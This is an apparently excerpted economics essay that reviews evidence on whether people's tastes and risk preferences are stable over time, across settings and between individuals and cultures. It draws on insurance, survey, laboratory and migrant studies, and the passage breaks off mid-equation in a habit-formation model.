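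A crash can make people more cautious without changing their tastes, because it makes some of them poorer, and many fixed utility functions imply that people take fewer risks when they have less wealth. Malmendier and Nagel therefore compared people with similar wealth and income. They also found that poor stock returns did not keep people away from bonds, and poor bond returns did not keep them away from stocks. If lost wealth explained the caution, losses on either should have made people more cautious about both.

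The same finding counts against a general change in the taste for risk, which should also affect both, and fits better with a change in beliefs. Someone who has seen stocks do badly for most of her life may expect them to keep doing badly, which would give her good reason to avoid them even if she minds risk no more than anyone else. The published version of *Depression Babies* reports that people who had lived through low returns were also more pessimistic about future ones, which supports this reading. Malmendier and Nagel did not try to separate beliefs from preferences, and thought all their measures probably reflected both.

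Hoffmann and Post (2011), in *How Return and Risk Experiences Shape Investor Beliefs and Preferences*, measured beliefs and preferences separately by matching investors' brokerage records to monthly surveys. After good returns, investors expected higher returns and saw less risk, but they also reported more tolerance for risk. This is some evidence that preferences change as well as beliefs. However, an investor who has just made money may report more tolerance for risk partly because she now thinks her investments are less risky.

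Changes in wealth or beliefs are less likely to explain the results of experiments on fear. Goossens and Knoef cite research in which people became more averse to risk after watching a horror film. The film did not make anyone poorer or give them news about the economy, so it seems to have changed only how much they minded risk. Stigler and Becker might have replied that their hypothesis was about widespread or persistent behaviour, and that the fear caused by a film soon passes.

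## Whether preferences carry over from one setting to another

Even if a person's attitude to risk lasts for decades, economists can use it to predict her choices in a new market only if it is also stable across settings. *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) explains that researchers who model saving or insurance commonly take an estimate of risk aversion from one kind of decision and use it in a model of another. Standard theory permits this because it gives each person a single utility function over wealth. An estimate that fits only the choices it came from explains little more than a new utility function made up for each day's choices.

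### Car insurance and home insurance

A deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. Suppose a household can cut its deductible from $500 to $250 on both its car and its home. For the car, the chance of a claim is 10 per cent a year, and the lower deductible costs an extra $40. For the home, the chance is 2 per cent, and the extra cost is $15. On average the lower deductible saves $25 on the car and $5 on the home, less than it costs in both cases. The household buys it for the home but not for the car.

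In expected utility theory, a person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose also that the household's caution doesn't depend on its wealth and that it makes at most one claim a year on each policy. Its refusal for the car then implies that it would pay at most about $665 to avoid a coin toss that costs $1,000 on tails. Its purchase for the home implies that it would pay at least $785, so no single attitude to risk fits both choices.

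Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, tested whether households showed the same risk aversion in three deductibles they had chosen for their cars and homes. They assumed that households maximize expected utility using the true probability of a claim, and that claims arrive at random at a constant rate, which can differ by household and type of cover. They rejected the hypothesis that each household has one level of risk aversion. Many households seemed more averse to risk when insuring their homes than their cars, and the result held under several changes to the assumptions.

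### Six choices by one company's employees

Einav and colleagues studied employees of the American aluminium company Alcoa. In 2004 the company introduced new benefits, so many employees had to make fresh choices. The 12,752 employees in the sample chose coverage for five kinds of insurance and decided how much of their retirement contributions to put into the two safest funds. The researchers could rank the options for each choice by how much financial risk they left with the employee. The riskiest health plan, for instance, had a $3,000 deductible for families, while the safest had none and cost about $1,000 a year more on average.

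The researchers asked whether employees who took more risk than their colleagues in one choice also did so in the others. These are the rank correlations:

| | Health | Drugs | Dental | Short-term disability | Long-term disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.40 | | | | |
| Dental | 0.24 | 0.28 | | | |
| Short-term disability | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 | | |
| Long-term disability | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.59 | |
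| Retirement account | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Some of the agreement between insurance choices could come from poor health, which makes every kind of health cover more valuable. But when Einav and colleagues allowed for employees' predicted and actual claims, the average correlation fell only from 0.188 to 0.164 by one of their methods.

Even perfectly stable preferences can produce low correlations like these. Suppose the safe option is so cheap in one menu that 99 of 100 employees take it, and so expensive in another that only the most risk-averse employee does. Each employee may have the same attitude to risk in both choices, yet the correlation between the choices is about 0.01.

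Einav and colleagues therefore looked for fairer comparisons, including one with personal characteristics such as age, sex and pay. These accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in employees' choice of health plan, whereas an employee's other five choices accounted for about 23 per cent. For the retirement account, personal characteristics accounted for 4.3 per cent and the other choices for 0.4 per cent.

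Einav and colleagues also compared each employee's health plan in 2003 with the one the same employee chose from the redesigned menu in 2004. The correlation was 0.198, no higher than many of the correlations between different kinds of insurance. Between 2004 and 2005, when the menus did not change, correlations were between 0.85 and 0.9. They attribute this to inertia. An economist who had data only from 2004 and 2005 could easily have mistaken that inertia for a lasting attitude to risk.

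### A common ranking without a common level

The two insurance studies seem to disagree because they tested different claims. People can keep the same ranking by caution across settings, as they can over time, even if everyone's level of caution changes. Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum tested whether each person's level of caution was the same across settings. Einav and colleagues mainly tested whether people kept their ranking, because measuring levels requires many more assumptions about what people expect to happen to them.

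Einav and colleagues did partly test whether people's level of risk aversion stayed the same across settings. For each of an employee's six choices, they worked out the range of risk aversion that would justify it, then counted the employees whose ranges overlapped. For each kind of choice, they allowed one adjustment that scaled expected losses up or down equally for every employee. It could represent excessive optimism about disability, for example, or the way the company presented the options. With the most favourable adjustments, 31 per cent of employees made choices that fit a single level of risk aversion. Without any adjustments, the share fell to 5.3 per cent according to the paper's text, or 8 per cent according to its table, so they too found that few people had a common level when they required one. Adjusting for the retirement account alone brought the share back to 28 per cent.

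Some of this consistency is automatic, because anyone who always picks the safest option fits a single, very cautious attitude, whatever the prices. Five per cent of employees did this across all six choices. Across the five insurance choices, 38 per cent of employees chose consistently, and 26 of those 38 percentage points came from people who always picked the safest option. People who always pick the safest option may be consistently cautious, or they may just have ticked the last box on every list.

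A company launching a new kind of health-related insurance could therefore use employees' existing choices to guess which of them would want more cover than their colleagues. But the level of risk aversion implied by those choices would be a poor basis for forecasting how many employees would buy it.

Even the ranking of households may not carry over when the stakes are very different. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' deductibles on three kinds of property insurance with the limits they chose on two kinds of liability insurance. Much more money is at stake in choosing a liability limit, which caps what the insurer will pay if the household harms somebody else. The ranking was stable across choices with similar stakes, but not across choices with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this.

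### Laboratory tasks and self-descriptions

A person's choices agree poorly from one laboratory task to the next, even though researchers can give everyone the same problem and often state the odds. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) had 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin spend a day completing 39 measures of risk-taking. Twenty-two were self-descriptions, eight recorded how often people did risky things such as smoking or gambling, and nine came from tasks such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that may burst.

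Frey and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.20 among self-descriptions, 0.08 among tasks, and 0.06 between self-descriptions and tasks. When they ranked participants on each task and averaged the ranks, the result was almost the same as if they had ranked people at random.

Noise explains part of this, since Bagaïni and colleagues found choice tasks much less reliable than self-descriptions. Researchers may also have compared crude scores, such as the number of risky choices, instead of estimating the preferences behind them. Andreas Pedroni and colleagues examined this possibility in a 2017 study of six ways of eliciting risk preferences. *Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018) reports that Pedroni's team described people's choices with expected utility theory and with cumulative prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and distort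 probabilities. Using these theories did not raise the correlations between tasks.

Frey and colleagues did find a general factor of risk preference, *R*, analogous to the general factor of intelligence. They extracted it using a statistical model that separates what all the measures share from what only some of them share. *R* accounted for 61 per cent of the variation that the model explained. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used to Capture Individual Differences*, which draws on the same project, reports a correlation of 0.85 between people's scores on *R* six months apart, though only 109 people took the tests twice.

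But *R* came from self-descriptions and was also related to reported habits such as smoking. Mata and colleagues point out that it did not extend to the tasks, so, like a single self-rating, it does little to predict which of two gambles someone will take.

It is also unclear how well a general attitude predicts behaviour once more specific traits are known. Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026), in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, asked 760 people how often they took everyday risks. General risk preference predicted their answers on its own, but not once the researchers allowed for other traits. Impulsivity was the strongest predictor, followed by sensation seeking (a liking for new and intense experiences). Attitudes to health and social risks also predicted their answers.

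This conflicts less with the earlier finding than it might seem, because Frey and colleagues included questionnaires on impulsivity and sensation seeking among their measures of risk preference. Mata and colleagues suspect that these are largely different names for one trait. If so, Asp and colleagues may have split the general factor into parts and found that the parts predict better than a short questionnaire about the whole.

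### Measuring more than risk aversion

A person's attitude to risk may also have more than one dimension, even if she has only one utility function. Suppose a pupil will receive either €20 or €60 and must add a coin toss, for €10 more or €10 less, to one of the two amounts. If she prefers to add it to the €60, economists call her *prudent*. If she must add two independent tosses and prefers to add one to each amount rather than both to the same amount, they call her *temperate*. Two people can be equally risk-averse in general but differ in prudence and temperance.

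In *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, Schneider and Sutter (2026) measured the risk attitudes of 658 pupils at four German schools. They estimated each pupil's utility curve from 18 choices between a sure payment and a lottery with an even chance of two other payments. If a pupil is indifferent between 56 tokens for certain and an even chance of 0 or 140, for example, the utility of 56 is halfway between the utilities of 0 and 140. The researchers then offered lotteries between 0 and 56 and between 56 and 140, which the pupil might value at 24 and 94 tokens. The steps from 0 to 24, 56, 94 and 140 all add the same utility but get longer, so each extra token is worth less to him the more he has, which means he is risk averse. He is prudent if the value of an extra token falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

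Schneider and Sutter found that prudence was strongly related to pupils' reports of addictive smartphone use and other health-related behaviour. Temperance was related to investment and cautious planning. Risk aversion was related only to efforts to prevent mishaps, eco-friendly behaviour and a preference for competitive pay. They also found that the usual survey question about willingness to take risks predicts behaviour partly because the answers reflect prudence and temperance.

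If this holds for adults, some earlier attempts to predict behaviour from laboratory choices failed because they measured the wrong feature of the utility function. That would make stability across settings more plausible. However, a correlation between prudence and phone use doesn't show that a single utility function, with the same parameters, would predict both the lottery choices and the hours on the phone. Schneider and Sutter also relied on pupils' reports of their own behaviour.

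### Single people and couples

A change of setting can also be social. Economists who study how couples share their money usually see only what the couple buys together, so they often assume that a married woman has the same preferences as a single one and use single people's purchases to work out who gets what. Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, tested this assumption without observing any marriages or divorces.

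The test has four steps:

1. Sort single men and single women into types by what their purchases at different prices reveal about their preferences, using GARP.
2. Sort couples into types too. Because two people with different preferences decide together, the test for couples asks whether their purchases could be the efficient result of any two fixed sets of preferences.
3. Match each spouse in a couple with a single person of the same sex, and ask whether the couple's purchases would still make sense if the spouses had those single people's preferences.
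4. Check whether some mixture of the matches that pass could produce the whole pattern of purchases by couples, single men and single women.

Suppose couples' purchases make sense only if at least 40 per cent of husbands have a certain type of preference, but no more than 10 per cent of single men could have it. Then the assumption that preferences carry over from single to married life fails, because there are too few single men of that type. Hubner rejected this assumption using Dutch, Russian and Spanish surveys that followed households over time.

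This is a serious problem for anyone using single people's purchases to divide up a couple's budget. It is weaker evidence that marriage changes people's preferences, because Hubner did not follow anyone between single and married life. People may sort themselves into marriage by taste. If nearly everyone with a certain taste were married, too few single people would share it to match them, even if nobody's preferences had changed. Hubner recognises that sorting can make the two groups differ, and so treats stability as a claim about the mix of preferences in each group.

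A defender of fixed tastes could also appeal to household production. A pot of stew costs less per portion when two people eat it, so a couple may buy different things than two single people with the same tastes would. Hubner considers extending the test to goods that spouses share. But purchases alone would not show how much time a couple saves by cooking once for both.

### A wrong model or an unstable person

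Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum tested several assumptions jointly, including stable preferences, and their households' choices were inconsistent with the combination. The households' preferences may have been stable and expected utility theory wrong. Einav and colleagues note that Barseghyan and other co-authors later explained the conflicting deductibles with a different theory of choice. In *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016) assumed, rather than tested, that each household's preferences were the same across three kinds of cover, and used that assumption to narrow down which preferences could explain its deductibles. Their model included expected utility theory as a special case but also allowed several departures from it.

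One such departure is to let people give an outcome more or less weight than its probability. The household in the opening example can then be consistent. Suppose it treats a 2 per cent chance as 7 per cent and a 10 per cent chance as 15 per cent, and has no other aversion to risk. Cutting the deductible by $250 is then worth $17.50 on the home, more than the $15 price, and $37.50 on the car, less than the $40 price. The household therefore buys the lower deductible for the home and refuses it for the car, as before.

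This defence is reasonable, but it lets the economist choose a whole curve of weights when each household has made only a few choices. *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, by Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, surveys both kinds of theory and the difficulties of estimating them from what people buy. The defence has content only if the same weights apply in every setting. If the household gives a 10 per cent chance a weight of 15 per cent when insuring its car, it should do the same when insuring its roof and its luggage.

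There is some reason to doubt that allowing for distorted probabilities will make preferences stable across settings. Mata and colleagues describe experiments in which people act as if they give rare events too much weight when they read the odds, but too little when they learn the odds by trying the gamble repeatedly. If the weights depend on how people learned the odds, the instability has moved from the utility function to the weights. Pedroni and colleagues' results also count against this defence of stable preferences, since one of the theories they tried allows for distorted probabilities and the correlations between tasks stayed low. But the laboratory tasks are so noisy that even the right theory might not have raised the correlations much.

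People may also be mistaken about the odds. Claims records can show how often a household had an accident, but not how often it expected one. *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus* (Starc, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) shows that if people choose from sufficiently varied menus, an economist can separate their aversion to risk from the risk they face, without claims records and without assuming that their expectations are accurate. Suppose one woman thinks she has a 10 per cent chance of a large loss and cares only about averages, while another thinks her chance is 5 per cent but dislikes risk. The table shows the most each would pay to reduce her deductible.

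| Reduction in deductible | Expects 10%, indifferent to risk | Expects 5%, averse to risk |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $750 | $25 | $58 |
| $750 to $500 | $25 | $39 |
| $500 to $250 | $25 | $25 |
| $250 to $0 | $25 | $16 |

An economist who saw only their choice between deductibles of $500 and $250 could not tell them apart, but could do so easily from their choice between $1,000 and $750. No menu of deductibles, however, could distinguish the first woman from someone who knows that her chance of a claim is 5 per cent but gives it a weight of 10 per cent. To distinguish those two, a researcher would have to ask them what they expect, or tell them the true odds and see whether their choices change.

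Mistakes may also hide a stable preference. Einav and colleagues found that the correlation between health insurance and retirement choices was 0.080 among employees who had adjusted their retirement accounts during the year, a sign that they paid more attention to their investments, and 0.047 among those who had not. One would expect such a difference if careless choices were hiding a common attitude, but 0.080 is still very low.

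The most direct way to tell a wrong model from unstable preferences would be to offer the same people car and home insurance with identical odds, losses and prices, and to make sure they believed the odds. A theory in which people distort probabilities in the same way everywhere implies that they will choose the same cover for both, unless they are indifferent. If many people repeatedly insured the home and left the car uninsured, changing the probability weights would not make the theory fit. Economists could also estimate one set of preferences and weights from two kinds of cover, use it to predict choices about a third, and compare those predictions with the predictions of a rival model that lets people's attitudes differ by setting.

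## Identical tastes and the measured differences between people and cultures

If preferences were stable across settings, an economist could predict a woman's choice of shares from her choice of insurance, and if tastes were identical, he could predict it from other people's choices. Being able to use other people's choices would help a great deal, because surveys often record only one purchase per person, and prices may differ more between towns than they change for any one shopper.

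Suppose Ruth lives where tea costs £1 a packet and coffee £2, and Clare lives where the prices are the other way round. Each has £10 to spend. If they have the same tastes, Clare's purchases show what Ruth would buy at Clare's prices. But the assumption of identical tastes can be false. If Ruth buys 2 packets of tea and 4 of coffee, and Clare buys 4 of tea and 2 of coffee, no single ranking can explain both purchases. Neither woman need have changed her tastes or chosen inconsistently, since they may like different things.

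### Treating a market as one person

Economists who model whole economies often treat all consumers as one "representative" individual who maximizes a single utility function. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains that identical tastes justify this only if they are also homothetic, which means that someone who becomes twice as rich buys twice as much of everything. If everyone spends a third of their income on tea, total spending on tea is a third of total income, however that income is distributed.

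But suppose everyone spends their first £10 on bread and half of anything above that on tea. Two people with £20 each spend £10 on tea between them. If one has £5 and the other £35, they spend £12.50 on tea, even though tastes, prices and total income are the same.

A representative consumer can also exist when tastes differ, provided that everyone's tastes are homothetic and each person's share of total income never changes. So identical tastes are neither sufficient nor necessary for a representative consumer. Kirman thinks few economists would find either set of conditions plausible.

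Without assumptions about how tastes and incomes differ between people, very little of what economists assume about individuals carries over to the market. Hugo Sonnenschein and Gérard Debreu showed in the 1970s that total demand in an economy where people trade what they own need have only three properties: it changes continuously with prices, it respects the overall budget, and it depends only on relative prices. A market can therefore violate the weak axiom of revealed preference although nobody in it does. This is the reverse of Becker's random shoppers, whose average purchases can look consistent when their individual choices are not. An economist who finds a contradiction in national figures can't conclude that anyone's tastes have changed unless she also assumes something about how tastes and incomes differ.

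A representative consumer may be a poor guide to policy even if she always buys what the market buys. Kirman describes an example by Michael Jerison in which the representative prefers one of two situations and every person she represents prefers the other.

### Arrow's objection

In *Rationality of Self and Others in an Economic System* (1986), Kenneth Arrow argued that individual rationality implies little by itself, that economists credited it with results that depended on other assumptions, and that other theories of behaviour would explain much of the same evidence. One of his examples was habit. A shopper might, like Becker's inert consumers, change her purchases as little as her budget allows when prices change. If she has £12 and tea and coffee cost £2 a packet, she might buy 4 packets of tea and 2 of coffee. When tea rises to £4, the nearest bundle she can afford is 2.4 of tea and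 1.2 of coffee, so she buys less tea, as the law of demand predicts. When tea falls back to £2, the nearest bundle that uses up her money is 3.6 of tea and 2.4 of coffee. Someone maximizing a fixed utility function would have returned to 4 and 2, unless she was indifferent between the two bundles.

To get interesting predictions, economists have to say how people's utility functions are related. The strongest such assumption is homogeneity, under which everyone has the same utility function. Zeckhauser (1986), in *Comments*, mentions a milder version in his summary of Arrow's argument, in which utility functions may differ, but only with something observable, such as family size. This version is easier to defend and still has content, because it would be false if two families, both with three children, faced the prices that Ruth and Clare faced and made the same purchases as they did.

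Arrow objected to homogeneity mainly because it removes a basic reason to trade. If one man loves tea, another loves coffee, and each owns three packets of tea and three of coffee, they can both gain by swapping. If they instead have the same tastes and like some variety, no swap can make both better off.

People with identical tastes could still have reason to trade. In *Arbitrage, Gains from Trade and Social Diversity* (1993), gains from trade depend on differences in what people own as well as in what they want. If one man owns six packets of tea and another owns six of coffee, they should swap some even if their tastes are identical. Stigler and Becker could appeal to differences in possessions and skill to explain why a surgeon pays a gardener.

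Trade in shares is harder to explain if everyone has the same tastes. An investor who hears bad news about a company may want to sell his shares, but his offer should make another investor with the same tastes and similar holdings suspicious. Zeckhauser notes Arrow's point that trades between speculators based only on different information can't make sense for both of them. Differences in patience or willingness to bear risk would give them another reason to trade, but so would a sudden need for cash, which is a constraint rather than a taste. The volume of trade therefore doesn't prove that tastes differ, but an economist who assumes identical tastes needs a good deal of other variation among investors to explain it.

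### Six traits in 76 countries

The Global Preference Survey is the largest attempt to measure how far people's preferences differ. Falk, Anke Becker and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*. In 2012 the polling company Gallup put 12 questions to about 80,000 people in 76 countries, which together have roughly 90 per cent of the world's population and income. The samples were nationally representative, typically with about 1,000 people per country.

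The researchers selected the questions through an experiment in which people in Germany made choices for real money and answered a long list of survey questions. They kept the questions that best predicted the choices, and used the same experiment to set the weights for combining the answers. In the patience measure, for example, choices between a payment today and a larger one in a year count for 71 per cent, and people's own account of how willing they are to wait counts for 29 per cent.

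In the staircase procedure for payments, a person who prefers the money today is next offered more for waiting, and one who prefers to wait is offered less. Five such questions sort people into 32 levels. The researchers scaled the sums to each country's median household income and asked people to assume there was no inflation.

For each trait, the table gives one question and the share of the variation among all 80,000 people that comes from differences between countries' averages.

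| Trait | One of the questions | Share between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | Money today or more in 12 months? | 13.5% |
| Risk taking | A sure sum or an even chance of a larger one? | 9.0% |
| Positive reciprocity | How valuable a gift for a stranger who helped you? | 12.0% |
| Negative reciprocity | How willing are you to take revenge at a cost? | 7.0% |
| Altruism | How much of an unexpected €1,000 would you donate? | 12.3% |
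| Trust | Do other people have only the best intentions? | 8.2% |

Falk and colleagues acknowledge that trust is at least partly a belief, so it bears less directly on whether tastes differ.

For each trait, the averages of about four fifths of all pairs of countries differed by more than chance would easily explain. The ten most patient countries were all in western Europe or the English-speaking world. But people within a country differ much more than country averages do. Average patience in western Europe is about 0.65 standard deviations higher than in sub-Saharan Africa. If answers followed a bell curve with the same spread in both regions, a randomly chosen western European would be more patient than a randomly chosen sub-Saharan African only about two times in three.

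Random measurement errors mostly cancel out in a national average but remain in the differences between individuals, so they make countries look more alike than they are. Self-ratings of risk have an average reliability of 0.61. If the risk measure were that reliable, differences between countries would make up about 15 per cent of the reliable variation instead of 9, and most of it would still lie within countries.

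The answers also predict what people do. Patient people were more likely to save and had more education. People more willing to take risks were more likely to be self-employed and to smoke, and altruistic people gave more to charity and volunteered more. These relationships were in the same direction in almost all the countries. Across countries, average patience was strongly correlated with income per head, and average willingness to take revenge was strongly correlated with the frequency of armed conflict.

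None of these correlations shows the direction of causation. Patience may lead people to save, but having savings may also lead people to give more patient answers, because they can afford to wait for a larger payment.

### Whether the same answer means the same thing

When a person is asked to choose between money now and more money later, her answer depends on her circumstances as well as her patience. However impatient she is, a woman who can borrow at 10 per cent a year should accept any offer that pays much more than 10 per cent for waiting a year, because she can borrow what she needs today and repay it from the later payment. Another woman with the same tastes, who has a bill due this week and can borrow only at 60 per cent, may sensibly refuse an extra 40 per cent. Scaling the sums to local incomes doesn't remove this difference. A follower of Stigler and Becker could therefore attribute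 part of the gap in measured patience between rich and poor countries to differences in access to cheap credit.

A 2022 study of 13,629 people in 61 countries, led by Kai Ruggeri, gives this reading some support. Richer and poorer groups did not differ significantly in how they made such choices, but a country's inequality and wider financial conditions were correlated with its people's answers.

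Self-descriptions raise a different problem, because people may compare themselves with those around them. A farmer in a village of gamblers may call himself cautious and still take more risks than a self-described daredevil elsewhere. Michal Bauer, Julie Chytilová and Edward Miguel tested the German questions in 2020 on people with low incomes in Nairobi. Hypothetical choices about time, risk and giving predicted what people did when real money was at stake, but self-descriptions did not. The choices are therefore safer evidence for comparing countries. However, self-description has slightly more than half the weight in the global measure of risk taking, and the national averages for revenge and trust rest entirely on it.

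Countries also rank differently when surveys ask different questions. Falk and colleagues compared their results with the World Values Survey, whose closest question about patience is whether children should learn thrift. Countries' scores on the two patience measures had a correlation of only 0.09, compared with 0.49 for trust, where the two surveys' questions are more alike. The low correlation may just mean that approving of thrift in children is different from being patient, but it is still a reason not to infer a nation's tastes from whatever question about values is available.

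### Dividing money in small societies

In a project they reported in 2001, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues compared cultures by having members of 15 small societies of foragers, herders and farmers play the ultimatum game for real stakes. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and an anonymous second player accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Two players who cared only about money would agree on a tiny offer, since a little is better than nothing.

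Average offers ranged from 26 per cent of the sum among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Students in industrial countries usually offer 40 to 50 per cent. The Machiguenga accepted almost every offer, however low, while the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes rejected offers of more than half the money.

Offers alone are weak evidence of tastes, because they also depend on how the proposer expects others to respond. Suppose somebody dividing $10 thinks that an offer of $2 has an even chance of rejection and that an offer of $5 is safe. The low offer gives him $4 on average and the high one $5, so he should offer half even if he is selfish. The risk of rejection he expects is a constraint, and it could differ between societies whose proposers have identical tastes.

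Rejections are better evidence, because the second player faces no such uncertainty. If she chooses nothing over $2 in a game she will play once with a stranger, she seems to care about something besides the money. In the New Guinea societies, accepting a large gift puts a person under an obligation to the giver, which would be a cost in ordinary life. But the players were anonymous, so the giver could not claim anything in return. Players who rejected large offers either misunderstood the game or disliked being indebted even when no one could hold them to the debt. An economist can call that dislike a cost, but only the player feels it.

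Offers were higher where people traded more in markets and where their work, such as whaling, depended on cooperation outside the family. Individuals' age, sex and wealth explained little of the variation. In a second round of experiments, published in 2010, Henrich's team also used a game in which the recipient cannot refuse. People in communities that bought more of their food still gave more, so fear of rejection can't be the whole explanation.

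### Migrants who keep buying what they grew up with

People in different places face different prices, shops and neighbours, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in their behaviour comes from taste. Comparing migrants with locals can help, because they share the same present surroundings but have different pasts.

Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2010), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, combined records of American households' grocery purchases with a survey of where they had lived. The market shares of leading brands vary widely between states. Bronnenberg and colleagues compared migrants with lifelong residents of the same place, which held current prices, availability and advertising constant.

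Migrants closed about 60 per cent of the gap between their old state and their new one as soon as they moved. Half of the remaining gap was still there more than 20 years later. For example, if 80 per cent of the people who buy one of two leading coffees choose the first brand in the old state, and 30 per cent do in the new one, about 50 per cent of migrants choose it on arrival. Slightly more than 40 per cent still do 20 years later. The immediate change measures the effect of present circumstances. From the part of the gap that persists, the researchers concluded that differences in brand preference explain 40 per cent of the geographic variation in market shares.

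In "The Caloric Costs of Culture" (2016), David Atkin found that people who had moved between Indian states bought fewer calories per rupee than their neighbours, because they kept buying the foods favoured in their home states even where these were expensive. For example, if a rupee buys 400 calories of wheat or 300 of rice, a family that spends 7 of its 10 rupees on rice and 3 on wheat gets 3,300 calories, while neighbours who spend 3 on rice and 7 on wheat get 3,700. Atkin estimated that the worst-affected migrants would have consumed 7 per cent more calories with their neighbours' preferences, and the shortfall was serious for families who were short of food.

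The results rule out the simplest version of the 1977 thesis, in which everyone has the same tastes and responds only to present prices and incomes, but not the version with consumption capital. A cook who learned on rice may make a better dinner from it than from wheat, so a good dinner made with rice costs her less than the market price of rice suggests. Similarly, a coffee drinker has had years of practice in enjoying her usual brand.

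The first of these explanations is more plausible, because cooking is a skill that a researcher could observe. She could offer migrants and locals ready-cooked dishes of both kinds at the same price. If the migrants no longer favoured rice, their preference came from what they could cook. If they still did, a defender of identical tastes could say that they had more capital for appreciating rice, but that capital would be very hard to distinguish from a taste for rice.

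Bronnenberg and colleagues list habit, learning, advertising and peer influence as possible sources of brand preferences. Learning about quality fits the 1977 account best, since a newcomer may stay with the coffee she knows because she has not tried the other. But she needs only a few cups to find out whether she likes a coffee, so learning can't easily explain a difference that lasts for decades. Becker and Murphy's account of habit fits the persistence better, though, as with heroin, purchase records can't show whether the stock or the tastes are changing.

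### Different tastes in fixed proportions

Most economists who study demand now let tastes differ between people but hold the distribution of tastes fixed while prices change. If 30 per cent of shoppers have a strong taste for tea before a tax on it, economists assume that 30 per cent will have it afterwards. They call this a random utility model, because a shopper picked at random has a random utility function.

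The assumption can be tested even when nobody is observed twice. In the earlier example of the two tea and coffee budgets, a shopper with fixed tastes can't both buy fewer than 3⅓ packets of tea when tea costs £1 and coffee £2 and buy more than 3⅓ when the prices are reversed. So the share of people who do the first plus the share who do the second can't exceed 100 per cent. Suppose one survey finds 70 per cent doing the first, and another survey, of different people from the same population, finds 60 per cent doing the second. At least 30 per cent of the population would have to do both, so either the distribution of tastes must have changed or some people must be choosing inconsistently.

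Assuming a fixed distribution of tastes is weaker than assuming that each person's tastes are stable over time. If a tea lover and a coffee lover exchanged tastes between two surveys, the share of people preferring each drink would stay the same. Economists can therefore use a fixed distribution to forecast how a tax will affect total sales, but not what a given person will buy. They usually also assume a particular shape for the distribution, and some of their forecasts depend heavily on that shape.

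The model in *Price Heterogeneity* (2022) is much closer to the 1977 thesis than a fixed distribution of tastes is. All consumers have the same utility function but face, or believe they face, different prices. If the spread of those prices is stable in a certain sense from one observation to the next, the model has exactly the same implications as one in which everyone faces the same prices and tastes differ. An economist can therefore assume identical tastes whenever a fixed distribution of different tastes would fit the data, but purchases at market prices alone could never show that she was right.

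To see how many different tastes an economist needs, Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, looked for the smallest number of groups into which they could divide a set of shoppers so that one utility function fits all the purchases in each group. Ruth and Clare would have to go into different groups. A third shopper could join either of them if adding his purchase created no contradiction.

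Cosaert (2019), in *What Types are There?*, turned a version of this problem into one like colouring a map. Each person is a dot, and a line joins any two people whose combined choices violate the weak axiom. The smallest number of types is the smallest number of colours needed so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. If Ruth conflicts with Clare, and Clare with Tom, but Ruth and Tom don't conflict, two colours are enough because Ruth and Tom can share one.

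Crawford and Pendakur found that four or five types could explain every choice in a set of 500 observations, which suggests that economists rarely need a separate taste for each shopper. But their method finds only the smallest number of types that could have produced the data, and people in one group need not have the same tastes. As in the test for a single shopper, the result depends heavily on how often budgets cross. If all 500 shoppers had faced the same prices and spent the same amount, one type would have been enough even if no two people bought the same thing.

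### Whether differences in taste have illuminated anything

Economists now know that differences in tastes help explain significant behaviour, although Stigler and Becker wrote that assuming such differences had illuminated none. An economist who knew only present prices, incomes and advertising would not expect two neighbours to buy different coffees because one of them grew up in another state, or a poor family to eat too few calories in order to have rice. The researchers inferred these tastes from where people had come from, rather than inventing them to fit the purchases they wanted to explain, so the migrants' purchases could have proved the inference wrong.

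A defender of identical tastes could call whatever migrants bring with them capital instead of taste, but would then have to measure that capital separately, which would be especially hard for coffee brands.

The migrant studies nevertheless support Stigler and Becker's advice to keep looking for differences in prices. Atkin argued in 2013 that Indian regions came to favour the foods that grew well locally, because those foods were cheap and children grew up eating them. If he is right, price differences a generation ago can explain differences in taste today. It is less clear that this would work for the Global Preference Survey, where most of the variation is between people in the same country, many of whom grew up with much the same prices.

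## Whether explanation needs fixed preferences or only rules for how they change

Atkin argued that children come to like the foods that were cheap when they were growing up. If so, their tastes are neither fixed nor arbitrary. A region where rice had been cheap for generations but people still favoured wheat would count against his theory. Michael and Becker warned that changing tastes can explain anything, and Adams and colleagues proved a theorem about a single changing taste, but both the warning and the theorem concern tastes that may change in any way. Economists can avoid the problem by holding tastes fixed, or by stating a rule for how tastes change and keeping to it.

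### A habit rule that can fail

No fixed tastes can explain the purchases of the shopper discussed earlier. She had £10 to spend. When tea cost £1 a packet and coffee £2, she bought 2 packets of tea and 4 of coffee. After the prices swapped, she bought 4 of tea and 2 of coffee.

An economist suspects that she is acquiring a tea habit. He assumes that her utility from *x* packets of tea and *y* of coffee is *w<sub>t</sub>* ln *x* + ln *y*, which means that she spends *w<sub>t</sub>* times as much on tea as on coffee. He also assumes that each packet of tea she drinks raises *w* by the same amount, *k*:

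*w*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *w<sub>t</sub>* + *kx<sub>t</sub>*.

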